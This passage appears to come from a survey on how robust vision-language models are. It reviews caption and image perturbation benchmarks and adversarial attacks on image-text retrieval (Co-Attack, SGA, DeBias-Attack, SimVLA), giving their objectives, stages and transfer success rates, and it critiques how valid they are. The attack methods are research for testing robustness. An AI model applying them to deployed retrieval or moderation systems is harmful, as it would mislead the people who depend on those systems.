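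In a check of 100 posts, people rated the diluted posts almost as likely to be real as the originals (3.38 versus 3.61 out of 5). They did not judge whether each post still belonged to its original category. A sentence about rescue workers could move a post from "damage" to "rescue", and the classifier's new label would then be correct. Verma and colleagues also warn that the method works poorly for hate speech and fake news. The link between words and picture in a hateful meme is often indirect, so a plain description of the picture may make little sense beside the words.

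Ramshetty, Verma and Kumar (2023), in *Cross-Modal Attribute Insertions for Assessing the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Learning*, made smaller additions. Their method might turn "girl on a chair" into "little girl on a wooden chair". It finds objects that appear in both the picture and the text, puts a mask before each noun and takes BERT's three most likely words. It scores each word by

S = p + 5s + 5d,

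where p is the word's probability according to BERT, s its similarity to the attribute that an object detector found, and d the distance between the new caption and the picture in CLIP's embeddings. Each quantity is scaled to add up to 1 over the three words.

Suppose the detector finds a wooden chair, and p, s and d are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 for "wooden", 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 for "small", and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 for "broken". The scores are 5.0, 2.8 and 3.2, so the method inserts "wooden". But "broken" scores higher than "small" only because it makes the caption fit the picture less well. The d term is meant to expose weaknesses in the model, but it also favours false attributes.

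On image retrieval with CLIP, the insertions lowered mean reciprocal rank from 0.632 to 0.536. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the correct image's position, so first place counts as 1 and fourth as 0.25. CLARE, the word-level attack whose texts people could barely label in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, lowered it to 0.567. A more detailed caption should make the right image easier to find if the details are true.

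The second task resembled SNLI, with a picture in place of the first sentence. The F1 of METER, a model trained for this task, fell from 0.791 to 0.625 with the insertions and to 0.618 with CLARE. For retrieval captions, people preferred the insertions in 63% of cases and CLARE's changes in 26%. They also rated the altered captions about as good as unaltered ones (4.07 and 4.12 out of 5). Ramshetty and colleagues did not repeat these checks on the inference task, so the evidence is stronger for retrieval, although performance fell less there.

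### Whether a picture protects a fake-news detector

A picture might help a classifier withstand text attacks, because the attacker hasn't changed it. *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2022) tested five fake-news detectors on posts from Twitter and Weibo, a Chinese social network. The text attacks on Twitter were HotFlip, which changed up to 10% of characters, and VIPER, which replaces random letters with lookalikes. These attacks and a separate Chinese-language attack on Weibo lowered accuracy by at most 10 points. Image attacks lowered it by up to 60 points, to about 30%.

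Text attacks caused only a small loss because the detectors relied mainly on pictures, which left them vulnerable to swapped images. Chen and colleagues exchanged the texts of real and fake posts about the same event, and accuracy hardly changed. But when they gave fake posts the pictures from real ones, one detector recognised only 6.44% of the fake posts as fake. Someone spreading a false story could therefore attach a genuine photograph of the event instead of altering the text with gradients or misspellings.

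All five detectors used the same public image network, which made them easy to attack using gradients. Shrinking the altered pictures before classification raised accuracy by more than 30 points, but an attacker who knows about this step could include it when computing the gradient. Retraining on altered text embeddings helped the two detectors most sensitive to text attacks. The evidence on joint attacks is less clear, because Chen and colleagues report that attacking both image and text does more harm than attacking one, yet they give accuracies near 40% for joint attacks and about 30% for image attacks alone.

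The balance between text and image changes was different in *VLDBench* (Raza, Vayani and colleagues, 2025), a set of 31,339 news articles with pictures. GPT-4o labelled each article as likely or unlikely to contain disinformation, and people reviewed the labels. Text changes lowered the F1 of image-text models by 1.9 to 2.8 points and that of text-only models by 2.7 to 4.1. For the image-text models, image changes lowered F1 by about 3 points, mismatched pictures and text by 5 to 7, and changes to both inputs by 10 to 13.

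These figures need caution because the results list losses from image changes even for text-only models, which don't process images, and one text-only model has exactly the same figures as an image-text model. Some changes can also alter what the content means. Inserting "not" or "never" reverses the meaning of a sentence, and a mismatched picture can make an honest article misleading. Negation was the least valid text change for this reason, yet it lowered accuracy the most, by 9.4 points on average, compared with 5.8 for misspellings and 4.0 for synonyms.

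Raza and colleagues also trained smaller classifiers on the articles, with and without an image network, and tested them on clean and altered inputs. For the classifiers that used images, they altered both the text and the image.

| Classifier | F1, clean | F1, altered |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.6% | 74.1% |
| BERT with ResNet-34 | 85.5% | 71.5% |
| DistilBERT | 81.7% | 71.2% |
| DistilBERT with CLIP | 86.4% | 74.3% |

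Adding pictures improved both classifiers on clean articles. On altered articles, BERT did 2.6 points worse with pictures and DistilBERT did 3.1 points better, so a second input did not reliably protect the classifiers when that input could be altered too.

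## Sixteen kinds of caption perturbation tested on image-text models

Filters for memes and news posts assign labels, but image-text models also find pictures that match a caption and generate pictures from a description. Ordinary users often write the text for these tasks, with their own typos and habits of wording. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tested 12 models on such variation in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*. They altered captions in 16 ways and pictures in 17, and in the main experiments they chose the alterations without using the models being tested.

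### One caption in sixteen versions

Six of the text perturbations change characters, five change words and five reword the whole sentence. The table shows what each one does to "An orange metal bowl strainer filled with apples", a caption from COCO, a large set of captioned photographs.

The last two columns give results for zero-shot CLIP, meaning CLIP without further training on Flickr30K, the test dataset. RSum is the sum of R@1, R@5 and R@10 for both directions of retrieval, so the maximum is 600. CLIP scored 533.7 with the original captions.

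| Perturbation | Example | RSum | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard slips | "bowk", "witj" | 431.8 | 19.1% |
| Replaced letters | "towl", "fillet" | 435.2 | 18.5% |
| Swapped letters | "meatl", "stariner" | 444.6 | 16.7% |
| Inserted letters | "And" for "An", "atpples" | 450.5 | 15.6% |
| Deleted letters | "orang", "filed" | 451.3 | 15.4% |
| Scanning errors | "0range", "app1es" | 478.2 | 10.4% |
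| Synonyms | "alloy" for "metal" | 497.1 | 6.9% |
| Swapped words | "strainer bowl" | 503.3 | 5.7% |
| Inserted words | "old orange" | 509.6 | 4.5% |
| Deleted words | "filled" left out | 514.1 | 3.7% |
| Inserted punctuation | "bowl ? strainer" | 519.4 | 2.7% |
| Back-translation | "Apples are placed in" | 524.2 | 1.8% |
| Passive style | "Some apples are in" | 524.8 | 1.7% |
| Casual style | "bowl is filled with" | 529.3 | 0.8% |
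| Active style | "There are apples in" | 531.4 | 0.4% |
| Formal style | "contains apples" | 531.7 | 0.4% |

The impact score is the share of the clean score that a perturbation removes:

impact = (clean score − perturbed score) / clean score.

The relative drop is (533.7 − 431.8) / 533.7 = 19.1% for keyboard slips and (533.7 − 524.2) / 533.7 = 1.8% for back-translation through German. It averages 15.9% for the character changes, 4.7% for the word changes and 1.0% for the sentence changes.

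RSum may understate how much these losses matter to a user, because it also counts the right picture when it ranks as low as tenth. In text-to-image retrieval, the right picture ranked first for 66.0% of captions in the formal style but only 43.5% of captions with keyboard typos, a fall of about a third.

Each character and word perturbation has five levels of severity, and its score is the average over all five. At higher levels, each character is more likely to change, or more words change. The sentence perturbations have only one level, so there are 60 versions in total across the three types. Qiu and colleagues don't give the probabilities for the text levels, so it is unclear how many letters changed in a typical caption.

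### Checking that captions still fit

To remove captions whose meaning had changed, Qiu and colleagues embedded each original and altered caption with a separate language model and compared the embeddings. If the similarity was below a threshold, they altered the caption again, up to 100 times, and dropped it from the test if it still fell short.

This filter could affect the comparison in two ways. First, the language model also reads subword tokens, so a misspelling that a person can easily read can still lower the similarity score. The filter may have removed some of the most disruptive typos as a result. Second, repeating a random edit gives a new result each time, but repeating a back-translation usually gives the same one, so captions that changed a lot in translation would have dropped out, leaving the milder cases.

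Ten volunteers also judged 5,000 image-text pairs each, in which either the picture or the caption had changed, and accepted 99.0% as matching. However, a caption can still match its picture after losing a detail needed for retrieval. The casual version of the example leaves out "strainer", so it also fits any other picture of apples in an orange metal bowl.

### Retrieval results by model

The next table gives each model's average impact score over all text perturbations and, for comparison, its average over picture perturbations on Flickr30K. All models except the two marked zero-shot had further training on the dataset.

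| Model | Text, Flickr30K | Text, COCO | Pictures, Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 3.9% | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| ALBEF | 4.5% | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| TCL | 5.1% | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| CLIP | 5.9% | 11.9% | 8.3% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 7.8% | 13.4% | 6.5% |
| TCL, zero-shot | 11.0% | 9.3% | 24.2% |
| ViLT | 11.8% | 11.6% | 21.7% |

BLIP, which learned both to write captions and to match them to images, lost the least performance. Qiu and colleagues suggest that learning to generate text made it more robust, but they did not test this separately, and the models differ in many other ways. Further training on Flickr30K reduced CLIP's average performance loss from 7.8% to 5.9%.

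The perturbations reduced accuracy more in text-to-image retrieval than in image-to-text retrieval, where any of an image's five captions counts as a match. BLIP's text-to-image R@1 on Flickr30K was 22.9 points lower with keyboard typos than with captions rewritten in a formal style, while its image-to-text R@1 was 12.0 points lower.

Back-translation lowered the scores of CLIP, ALBEF and the further-trained TCL by between 0.9% and 1.8% on Flickr30K, and by between 2.6% and 3.4% on COCO. The COCO test has 5,000 pictures, compared with 1,000 for Flickr30K, so when a caption loses a detail, there are more similar pictures that the model could confuse with the right one.

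Qiu and colleagues conclude that image-text models are more sensitive to changes in pictures than in text. This was true of most models, but not of zero-shot CLIP on either dataset. On Flickr30K, keyboard typos harmed CLIP more than any of the 17 picture perturbations, the worst of which lowered its performance by 16.1%. The text averages include five sentence-level changes that did little harm, so a different mix of perturbations could lead to a different conclusion.

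Some of the smaller differences may come from how the scores were compared, because the clean scores were taken from the models' original papers and not from a new run. Inserted punctuation gives a rough check on them. With it, ALBEF and the further-trained TCL exactly matched their clean scores on Flickr30K, probably because their software removes punctuation. Zero-shot TCL also matched its clean score on COCO, but on Flickr30K it scored 548.6, below its clean score of 563.8. If 548.6 is the right baseline, zero-shot TCL's average loss on Flickr30K is 8.5%, not 11.0%.

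Zero-shot CLIP's results on COCO may also contain an error, because its RSum was almost the same under all six character perturbations (285.4 to 286.4). On Flickr30K, scanning errors lowered RSum only about half as much as keyboard typos did.

### Judging whether text and pictures agree

Qiu and colleagues also tested visual entailment, the picture-and-sentence inference task that Ramshetty and colleagues used. Text perturbations lowered the accuracy of ALBEF, TCL and METER by an average of 8.1–8.6% of their clean scores. TCL's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 65.2% with keyboard typos and to 74.3% with synonym replacement.

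Back-translation was more harmful here than in retrieval, lowering accuracy by 3.4 to 4.7 points, although the translation may have changed the correct label in some cases.

The style changes may have been too slight to test the models much. TCL scored exactly 79.84% on the validation set with each of the four styles and with inserted punctuation. Identical scores would be unlikely if the style changes had altered many of the sentences. Short descriptions often have no verb that can switch between active and passive, and the example of passive style, "Some apples are in an orange metal bowl strainer", isn't a passive sentence.

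The other classification task, visual reasoning, asks whether a statement about two pictures is true, so guessing gives about 50%.

| Captions | ViLT | TCL |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.7% | 80.5% |
| Replaced letters | 64.4% | 71.0% |
| Synonyms | 67.1% | 75.0% |
| Scanning errors | 69.2% | 75.9% |
| Back-translation | 74.5% | 80.7% |

Replacing letters did the most damage to both models, but synonyms did more than scanning errors.

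The visual reasoning results for ALBEF and BLIP are hard to trust. ALBEF's accuracy was close to 50% under every kind of change, even when the pictures were only brighter, which suggests a fault in the set-up. BLIP scored 87.8% with the active style and 75.6% with back-translation, compared with 82.5% on clean text. Its scores differ by multiples of about half a point, which suggests it was tested on around 200 items instead of the full set of nearly 7,000.

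### Objects missing from generated pictures

Typos can also affect generated pictures. Qiu and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, one caption for each of 5,000 COCO photographs and generated up to 16 pictures per caption. COCO lists the objects in each photograph, so they could use an object detector to count how many of those objects appeared. Their missing object rate is

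(N(altered) − N(original)) / N(original),

where N is the number of objects detected in pictures generated from the altered or original captions. A negative value means that objects are missing. The detector counts an object only if its confidence is above a threshold, and the table gives results for two thresholds with 16 pictures per caption.

| Perturbation | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
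| Replaced letters | −11.7% | −5.0% |
| Keyboard slips | −11.5% | −5.0% |
| Deleted letters | −10.9% | −2.0% |
| Synonyms | −6.9% | −0.6% |
| Deleted words | −4.5% | −2.5% |
| Scanning errors | −4.3% | −1.8% |
| Passive style | −0.8% | +3.4% |
| Back-translation | +0.5% | +1.4% |

Replacing letters removed the most objects at both thresholds, and keyboard slips removed nearly as many. The ranking of the other perturbations is less stable. At the lower threshold, deleting words removed more objects than deleting letters. The passive style added 3.4% at that threshold, more than most of the other perturbations removed, so differences of two or three points may not mean much.

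Another measure, FID, compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of a reference set, and lower scores are better. Stable Diffusion's FID rose from 130.9 with the original captions to 239.3 with keyboard slips, 188.5 with synonyms and 153.6 with back-translation. Back-translation therefore changed the pictures somewhat, although it didn't reduce the number of objects.

### Whether character noise does the most harm

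The retrieval results support the conclusion that character noise does the most harm. For every model on both datasets, even scanning errors, the mildest character perturbation, lowered RSum more than synonym replacement, the most harmful word perturbation. Qiu and colleagues also tested text-only models on film reviews and MNLI, and character changes again did the most harm.

However, the perturbations changed different amounts of text. In the example caption, keyboard slips alter two of the eight words, while synonym replacement and word deletion each affect one. Averaging over five unknown severity levels doesn't correct for this. A fairer comparison would misspell, replace or delete the same number of words.

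Even then, typos probably do more harm than deletions, because a misspelt word can add misleading tokens as well as remove the original word. Tao and colleagues found that changing one character disturbs more tokens than deleting a whole word. Typos also matter more in captions than in news articles, where many other words can indicate the topic. A caption has few words, and retrieval may depend on any one of them.

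These results are weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because nobody searched for the most harmful typo. Qiu and colleagues tested one optimised text attack, BERT-Attack, on models with further training. On Flickr30K, BERT-Attack lowered CLIP's RSum from 544.3 to 512.3, compared with 515.4 for random synonyms and 458.4 for random keyboard slips. Searching for harmful words therefore did barely more damage to CLIP than choosing synonyms at random. The search made a bigger difference against ALBEF, which lost 42.8 points to BERT-Attack, 15.8 to random synonyms and 71.5 to keyboard slips. The methods may have changed different numbers of words, so these scores don't show that searching does less damage than random edits.

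### Searching for videos

In *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations*, Schiappa, Vyas and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on models that find a video clip from a description. They used 35 text perturbations and 90 video perturbations. They measured relative robustness, the share of the clean score that remains after perturbation, which equals 1 minus the impact score.

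On MSR-VTT, a set of short clips of everyday activities, the models kept these shares of their scores:

| Text perturbation | Share of score kept |
|---|---|
| Style changes | 90–101% |
| Swapped words | 75–87% |
| Character changes | 71–81% |
| Words dropped by part of speech | 33–57% |

Dropping words did by far the most damage, but it often removed all the nouns or verbs from a description, which can leave too little to identify the clip. Among perturbations meant to keep the meaning, character changes usually did the most damage, though often by a small margin. One model did slightly worse with swapped words.

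The gap was much larger for COOT, a model that Schiappa and colleagues tested on cooking videos. COOT kept 18% of its score with character changes and 51% with swapped words. It takes its text features from a fixed copy of BERT, and the researchers suggest this makes it less robust because training can't adjust those features to the videos.

Perturbations could also reinforce each other. One model kept its full score when irrelevant words followed the description and 98% of it when compression degraded the video, but only 89% when both happened.

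### Adapted models and 87 text corruptions

Developers often adapt a general image-text model to a particular task. They can retrain all its parameters (full fine-tuning) or train a small added part, called an adapter, and leave the rest unchanged. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compares 11 such methods using 87 text corruptions and 96 picture corruptions. The table shows the average share of its accuracy that one model, CLIP-BART, kept at the highest severity. VQAv2 and GQA contain questions about pictures, and NLVR2 is the visual reasoning task that Qiu and colleagues used.

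| Task | Method | Text corrupted | Pictures corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Full fine-tuning | 73.7% | 84.9% |
| VQAv2 | Single adapter | 77.6% | 85.8% |
| GQA | Full fine-tuning | 66.9% | 89.2% |
| GQA | Single adapter | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| NLVR2 | Full fine-tuning | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| NLVR2 | Single adapter | 88.5% | 90.0% |

Character corruptions again did the most harm. The single adapter was slightly more robust to text corruption than full fine-tuning and trained only about 4% as many parameters. Training on more data raised clean accuracy but tended to lower the share of that accuracy the models kept on corrupted text.

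Corrupting the text did more damage than corrupting the pictures, the reverse of what Schiappa and colleagues found and of most of Qiu and colleagues' results. One reason is that the question defines the task, so damaging it can make the task impossible. Another is that the models can sometimes answer without the picture. When Chen and colleagues replaced every picture with a plain white one, the adapted models kept more than half of their accuracy on all three tasks. This is weak evidence on NLVR2, because guessing would keep about 68% of the fully fine-tuned model's accuracy.

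Some of the text corruptions delete all the nouns or verbs in a question, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily reflect a flaw in the model. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of similarity filter as Qiu and colleagues, but it can't rule out these cases.

### Rephrased questions

More recent models can answer questions about pictures in conversation, and users can phrase the same question in many ways. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) used a language model to write ten versions of each question in NaturalBench. This dataset pairs each question with two pictures that have different answers, so a model can't get both right from the question alone.

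For 67% of the items, Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave the same answer to the original question and all ten versions. In one example, it answered yes to "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" but no to "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" When Rosenfeld and colleagues translated the questions into 11 languages and asked for answers in English, the answer stayed the same throughout for 61% of the items.

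The answer changed on 33% of the items across ten rephrasings, but a single rephrasing may change far fewer. As with repeated back-translations, each version adds another chance of a change, and a rate of about 4% per version would be enough to reach 33% if the versions were independent. Some versions may also have changed the meaning, since a language model wrote them and Rosenfeld and colleagues report no human check.

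Answers that never changed were more often correct. Accuracy on the original questions was 85% for these items and 78.7% overall, which implies about 66% for the rest. Asking the same question in several ways could therefore help a user spot unreliable answers, although about 15% of the stable answers were still wrong.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but report figures only for changes to the pictures. The evidence on rephrasing comes from open models.

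### Rephrased captions and wrong details

A model that ignored its text would give the same result for every paraphrase, so a useful test must also check that the model responds when the meaning changes. Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, ran both checks on nine models with 40,000 COCO pictures. Some paraphrases only added a phrase such as "a photo of", while others used synonyms, the passive voice or a different order. Separate edits made the caption wrong by changing one object, colour or number, such as "dog" to "cat".

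For paraphrases, Lee measured the average change in cosine similarity between the caption and the picture. This change should be small. For wrong details, the similarity should fall, and Lee also counted how often the original caption scored higher than the wrong one. The version of CLIP tested has a medium-sized image encoder. OpenCLIP and EVA02-CLIP are later models of the same type, and SigLIP uses a different training objective.

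| Model | Change from paraphrase | Fall from wrong detail | Original scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.008 | 0.024 | 86.6% |
| OpenCLIP, largest | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% |
| EVA02-CLIP | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% |
| SigLIP, base | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47.4% |
| SigLIP2, base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 64.9% |

Raw similarities aren't fully comparable between models, because one model may spread its scores more widely than another. It is more informative to compare the effects of a wrong detail and a paraphrase within each model. A wrong detail moved CLIP's score three times as far as a paraphrase did, and EVA02-CLIP's six times as far. EVA02-CLIP's advantage shrank with more thorough paraphrases, which moved its score by 0.009, compared with 0.004 for simple added phrases.

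Lee attributes SigLIP's poor results to its training, which scores each image-text pair separately instead of ranking it against others. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because SigLIP classifies pictures well without extra training, which would be difficult if it could not match a picture of a dog to a caption that mentions a dog rather than a cat. A fault in the set-up is at least as plausible.

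Numbers were the hardest detail for CLIP. It ranked the original caption above the altered one 95.5% of the time when the altered caption had the wrong object, 82.7% when it had the wrong colour and only 66.5% when it had the wrong number.

Lee also combined the two kinds of edit by paraphrasing a caption and then making one detail wrong. With CLIP, these captions scored at least as high as the correct original about 25% of the time, compared with 13% for captions with only a wrong detail. The rate rose only from 9% to 12% for the largest OpenCLIP model and stayed at about 10% for EVA02-CLIP. In CLIP, rephrasing a caption can therefore sometimes raise its score enough to offset a wrong detail.

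## Caption edits that transfer from one image-text model to another

Qiu and colleagues altered most of their captions without using the models they tested. An attacker can instead search for the one word whose replacement most harms a model's performance. An attacker without access to the target model can run this search on another model, called the surrogate. Several attacks on image-text retrieval work this way, usually by changing both the caption and the picture. Caption edits tend to work about as often on other models as on the surrogate, but picture edits lose most of their effect.

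### Aiming one word at a picture

Let T(c) be the embedding of a caption c and I(v) the embedding of a picture v. The attacker looks for the altered caption c′ that

maximises −cos(T(c′), I(v)),

which means the caption with the lowest cosine similarity to its own picture. Only one word may change. The attacks use BERT-Attack's procedure to find an important word and list replacements for it, usually ten.

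Suppose the caption is "A brown dog catches a frisbee" and the important word is "dog". These similarities are invented.

| Word in the caption | Similarity to the picture |
|---|---|
| "dog" (original) | 0.31 |
| "puppy" | 0.30 |
| "animal" | 0.27 |
| "cat" | 0.21 |

The attack picks "cat", but a model with no weakness should also give that caption the lowest score, because the picture shows a dog. The objective rewards any fall in similarity, whether the new caption is true and the model scores it too low or the caption is simply false.

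### Co-Attack

In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) compared attacks on the picture alone, the caption alone, and both together. They changed one token of the caption and used ten gradient steps to shift each colour value in the picture by at most 2/255 of its range.

Changing both was usually more effective, but separate changes could cancel each other out. In one example, an altered picture switched ALBEF's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", but the answer stayed correct when the sentence changed independently as well. Co-Attack avoids this by coordinating the two. It changes the word first, because text allows only whole replacements, and then adjusts the picture to suit the altered caption. For CLIP, it looks for the picture v′ that maximises

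D(I(v′), I(v)) + 3 × D(I(v′), T(c′)),

where D is a measure of how far apart two embeddings are. The first term moves the picture away from the original picture, and the second moves it away from the altered caption. For models with a fusion module, Co-Attack applies the same idea to the combined embedding.

The table shows success rates at R@1 for image-to-text retrieval on Flickr30K, with full access to the model.

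| What changes | ALBEF | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 7.7% | 19.6% |
| Picture only | 60.0% | 56.2% |
| Both, separately | 65.7% | 64.0% |
| Both, with Co-Attack | 70.6% | 73.8% |

Coordination didn't always help. On COCO, Co-Attack succeeded against ALBEF slightly less often than separate changes did, at 58.8% compared with 60.5%.

In visual entailment, coordination raised the success rate against ALBEF from 70.6% to 79.3%. However, Zhang and colleagues used only pairs with the correct label "entailment". If a new word makes the sentence false, that label is no longer correct, and the attack can count as a success even when the model answers correctly.

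### Set-level Guidance Attack

Lu and colleagues found that Co-Attack transfers poorly. Image-caption pairs altered to attack ALBEF succeeded against it 77.2% of the time, but only 15.2% of the time against TCL, which has the same architecture and different training. They traced many of the failures to Co-Attack moving each picture away from only one of its five captions. When an altered picture no longer matched any of its captions on ALBEF, TCL still matched it to one of the four captions not used in the attack about half the time.

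Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) therefore uses all the captions, in three stages:

1. It changes one word in each caption cᵢ to lower its similarity to the original picture, maximising −cos(T(c′ᵢ), I(v)).
2. It changes the picture to lower its similarity to all the altered captions at once. It does this at five sizes s, from half to one and a half times the original, maximising −Σᵢ Σₛ cos(T(c′ᵢ), I(v′ₛ)), where v′ₛ is the altered picture at size s.
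3. It goes back to the original caption and chooses a new one-word edit, this time against the altered picture, maximising −cos(T(c′), I(v′)).

This table compares attacks made on ALBEF, again by R@1 for image-to-text retrieval. The two versions of CLIP differ in their image encoders. CLIP-ViT uses a transformer that divides the picture into patches, like ALBEF's encoder, and CLIP-CNN uses a convolutional network.

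| Attack | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 52.5% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 10.3% |
| Caption only (BERT-Attack) | 11.6% | 12.6% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Co-Attack | 77.2% | 15.2% | 23.6% | 25.1% |
| SGA | 97.2% | 45.4% | 33.4% | 34.9% |

SGA tripled Co-Attack's success rate on TCL. But on the two versions of CLIP, SGA did only 2 to 4 points better than BERT-Attack, which changed just the caption, and Co-Attack did worse than BERT-Attack.

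The extra captions also mattered less than expected from the reasoning behind SGA. The success rate on TCL was 45.9% with five captions and 40.0% with only one. With only one picture size, it was 34.0%. Starting and ending with the picture gave 45.8%, so the order of the stages made almost no difference.

### Text edits and image edits on other models

Lu and colleagues also measured the two halves of Co-Attack separately. These are the R@1 success rates in image-to-text retrieval for edits made on ALBEF. The set-up is different, with edits that target ALBEF's combined embedding, and some rates differ considerably from those above. For example, image edits alone succeed on ALBEF in 75.5% of cases here and 52.5% in the previous table.

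| Edits made on ALBEF | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 75.50% | 4.64% | 7.24% | 10.09% |
| Text only | 9.18% | 9.38% | 20.98% | 22.48% |

Image edits lost more than nine tenths of their success when transferred from ALBEF to TCL. Text edits lost none, and they worked more than twice as often on CLIP as on ALBEF, the model used to choose them. In text-to-image retrieval, where the altered caption is the query, text edits succeeded on 21.7% of captions on ALBEF, 20.4% on TCL and 31.7% on CLIP-ViT. The success rate of image edits fell from 83.6% on ALBEF to 11.3% on TCL and 13.5% on CLIP-ViT.

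Changing the surrogate made little difference to the text edits. The next table gives their image-to-text success rates for all four surrogates.

| Text edits made on | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 9.2% | 9.4% | 21.0% | 22.5% |
| TCL | 13.2% | 12.9% | 25.3% | 26.2% |
| CLIP-ViT | 7.6% | 8.4% | 28.3% | 29.9% |
| CLIP-CNN | 7.7% | 9.7% | 27.0% | 30.4% |

The success rate depends mostly on the target model. Text edits made using any of the four models succeed in 21–30% of cases against CLIP and 8–13% against ALBEF and TCL. CLIP may be more sensitive to wording, since its performance also dropped more than ALBEF's under the random text changes that Qiu and colleagues tested.

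Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) give a second set of measurements in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*. BERT-Attack's edits made on ALBEF succeeded in 11.9% of cases on ALBEF itself, 12.2% on TCL and 29.6% on CLIP-ViT. Edits made on CLIP-ViT succeeded in 9.8%, 11.6% and 28.8% of cases on the same three models. The pattern matches the first set of measurements, but both sets use the same attack, models and dataset, so these results don't show whether other kinds of word edit behave this way.

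The image edits in that paper could change each colour value by up to 8/255, four times the earlier limit. They succeeded on 92.2% of cases on ALBEF, 24.5% on TCL and 11.0% on CLIP-ViT. At the earlier limit, SGA's image edits also succeeded more often than its text edits on TCL (21.2% against 12.6%), but much less often on CLIP-ViT (10.9% against 27.2%). A stronger image attack can therefore outdo word edits on a closely related model, but these attacks fell well short of word edits on CLIP.

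### Correcting the image gradient

Yu and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of image edits to what they call surrogate-specific bias. The gradient reflects both the content of the picture and peculiarities of the surrogate that other models don't share. Their method, DeBias-Attack, estimates this bias by attacking an image with almost no content, made by averaging all the pictures in the dataset and adding a little random noise.

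The noise changes at every step. The method adds the resulting perturbation to the real picture and computes a reference gradient r there. It then removes most of the overlap between r and the main gradient g:

d = g − 0.9 × (max(g · r, 0) / ‖r‖²) × r.

The corrected direction d then helps update the picture. If g and r don't point in similar directions, the overlap is zero and the correction has no effect. After each picture update, DeBias-Attack also chooses a new replacement for one fixed word, based on the word's effect on similarity to both the original and the altered picture.

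For attacks made on ALBEF, the correction raised the success rate on CLIP-ViT from 56.9% to 70.1%. It lowered the rate on TCL slightly, from 93.3% to 91.9%, which fits the idea that closely related models share some peculiarities. The main results list 97.7% for TCL in what appears to be the same setting, so small differences on that model may not mean much.

### A shared weakness or a false caption

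Word edits might transfer because image-text models all learn from captioned pictures and may all depend too heavily on a few words. Qiu and colleagues' results give this some support, because random synonyms lowered retrieval scores on every model tested, even though many of the edited captions must still have been true.

The edits may also work because they remove the word that made the caption true. This would explain why the choice of surrogate hardly matters, since "cat" is wrong for a picture of a dog whichever model scores it. In Lee's test, CLIP nearly always scored captions with a wrong object lower than the originals, so a search for low similarity will tend to find captions that name the wrong object.

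Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in *On Success and Simplicity* that helps separate the effect of the new word from the loss of the old one. They attacked CLIP-ViT with pictures and captions that SGA had altered using ALBEF, then replaced each adversarial word with a random string. The success rate fell only from 32.4% to 30.3%. In a second test, which appears to have deleted the word, it fell to 27.9%. The altered pictures contributed some of these successes, but the attacker's choice of replacement added at most about 5 points.

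Ren and colleagues ran this to test defences that are given the position of the changed word, but it also suggests that most of the damage comes from losing the original word. That could still be a weakness in the model if a person could find the right picture from the remaining words. For "a brown … catches a frisbee", a person probably could if the collection had only one such picture.

None of the papers on Co-Attack, SGA, DeBias-Attack or SimVLA reports asking people whether the altered captions still described their pictures. Zhang and colleagues describe Co-Attack's replacements as consistent in meaning but report no test of this. Yu and colleagues rely on the one-word limit to keep the text plausible. Ren and colleagues, who developed SimVLA, point out that earlier attacks limited how many words could change but not what they could change to.

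Ren and colleagues compared each original word with its replacement and found an average cosine similarity of 0.94 for SGA and 0.95 for SimVLA. This is weak evidence that the replacements are valid, because words such as "dog" and "cat" also tend to have similar embeddings. A grammar checker is no better at catching invalid replacements. When Yu and colleagues ran DeBias-Attack's captions through one, the attack's success rate never fell by more than about 3 points.

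Without a human check of the edited captions, text and image edits can't be compared fairly. A change of 2/255 in the colours is almost invisible, so nearly every successful image edit causes a real error by the model. But an unknown number of the successful text edits made the caption false. If only half of those on TCL left the caption true, text and image edits would have caused real errors equally often on that model. On CLIP-ViT, the same would be true if about a third did.

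### SimVLA

BERT-Attack judges a word's importance by how much the caption's embedding changes when the word is removed. Ren and colleagues argue that an attack on retrieval should use the picture instead. In a caption such as "a dog plays with a ball under the guidance of owner", the word "owner" may matter to the sentence even though the picture shows no owner.

SimVLA changes each of SGA's three stages:

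1. It masks each word in turn and compares the caption's embedding with the picture's, averaged over four slightly noisy copies. It replaces the word whose absence moves the caption furthest from the picture.
2. Before changing the picture, it drops the word that matters least to the match, so that the picture moves away from a caption that describes mostly visible things.
3. It leaves out the third stage altogether.

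It also uses an existing optimisation method that favours image changes whose effect is less sensitive to small variations. The table shows the results of undoing one change at a time. Ren and colleagues made all the attacks on ALBEF, and the figures are success rates at R@1 for image-to-text retrieval on Flickr30K.

| Version | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SimVLA | 63.7% | 52.5% | 56.7% |
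| Word chosen from the caption alone | 60.9% | 41.6% | 50.2% |
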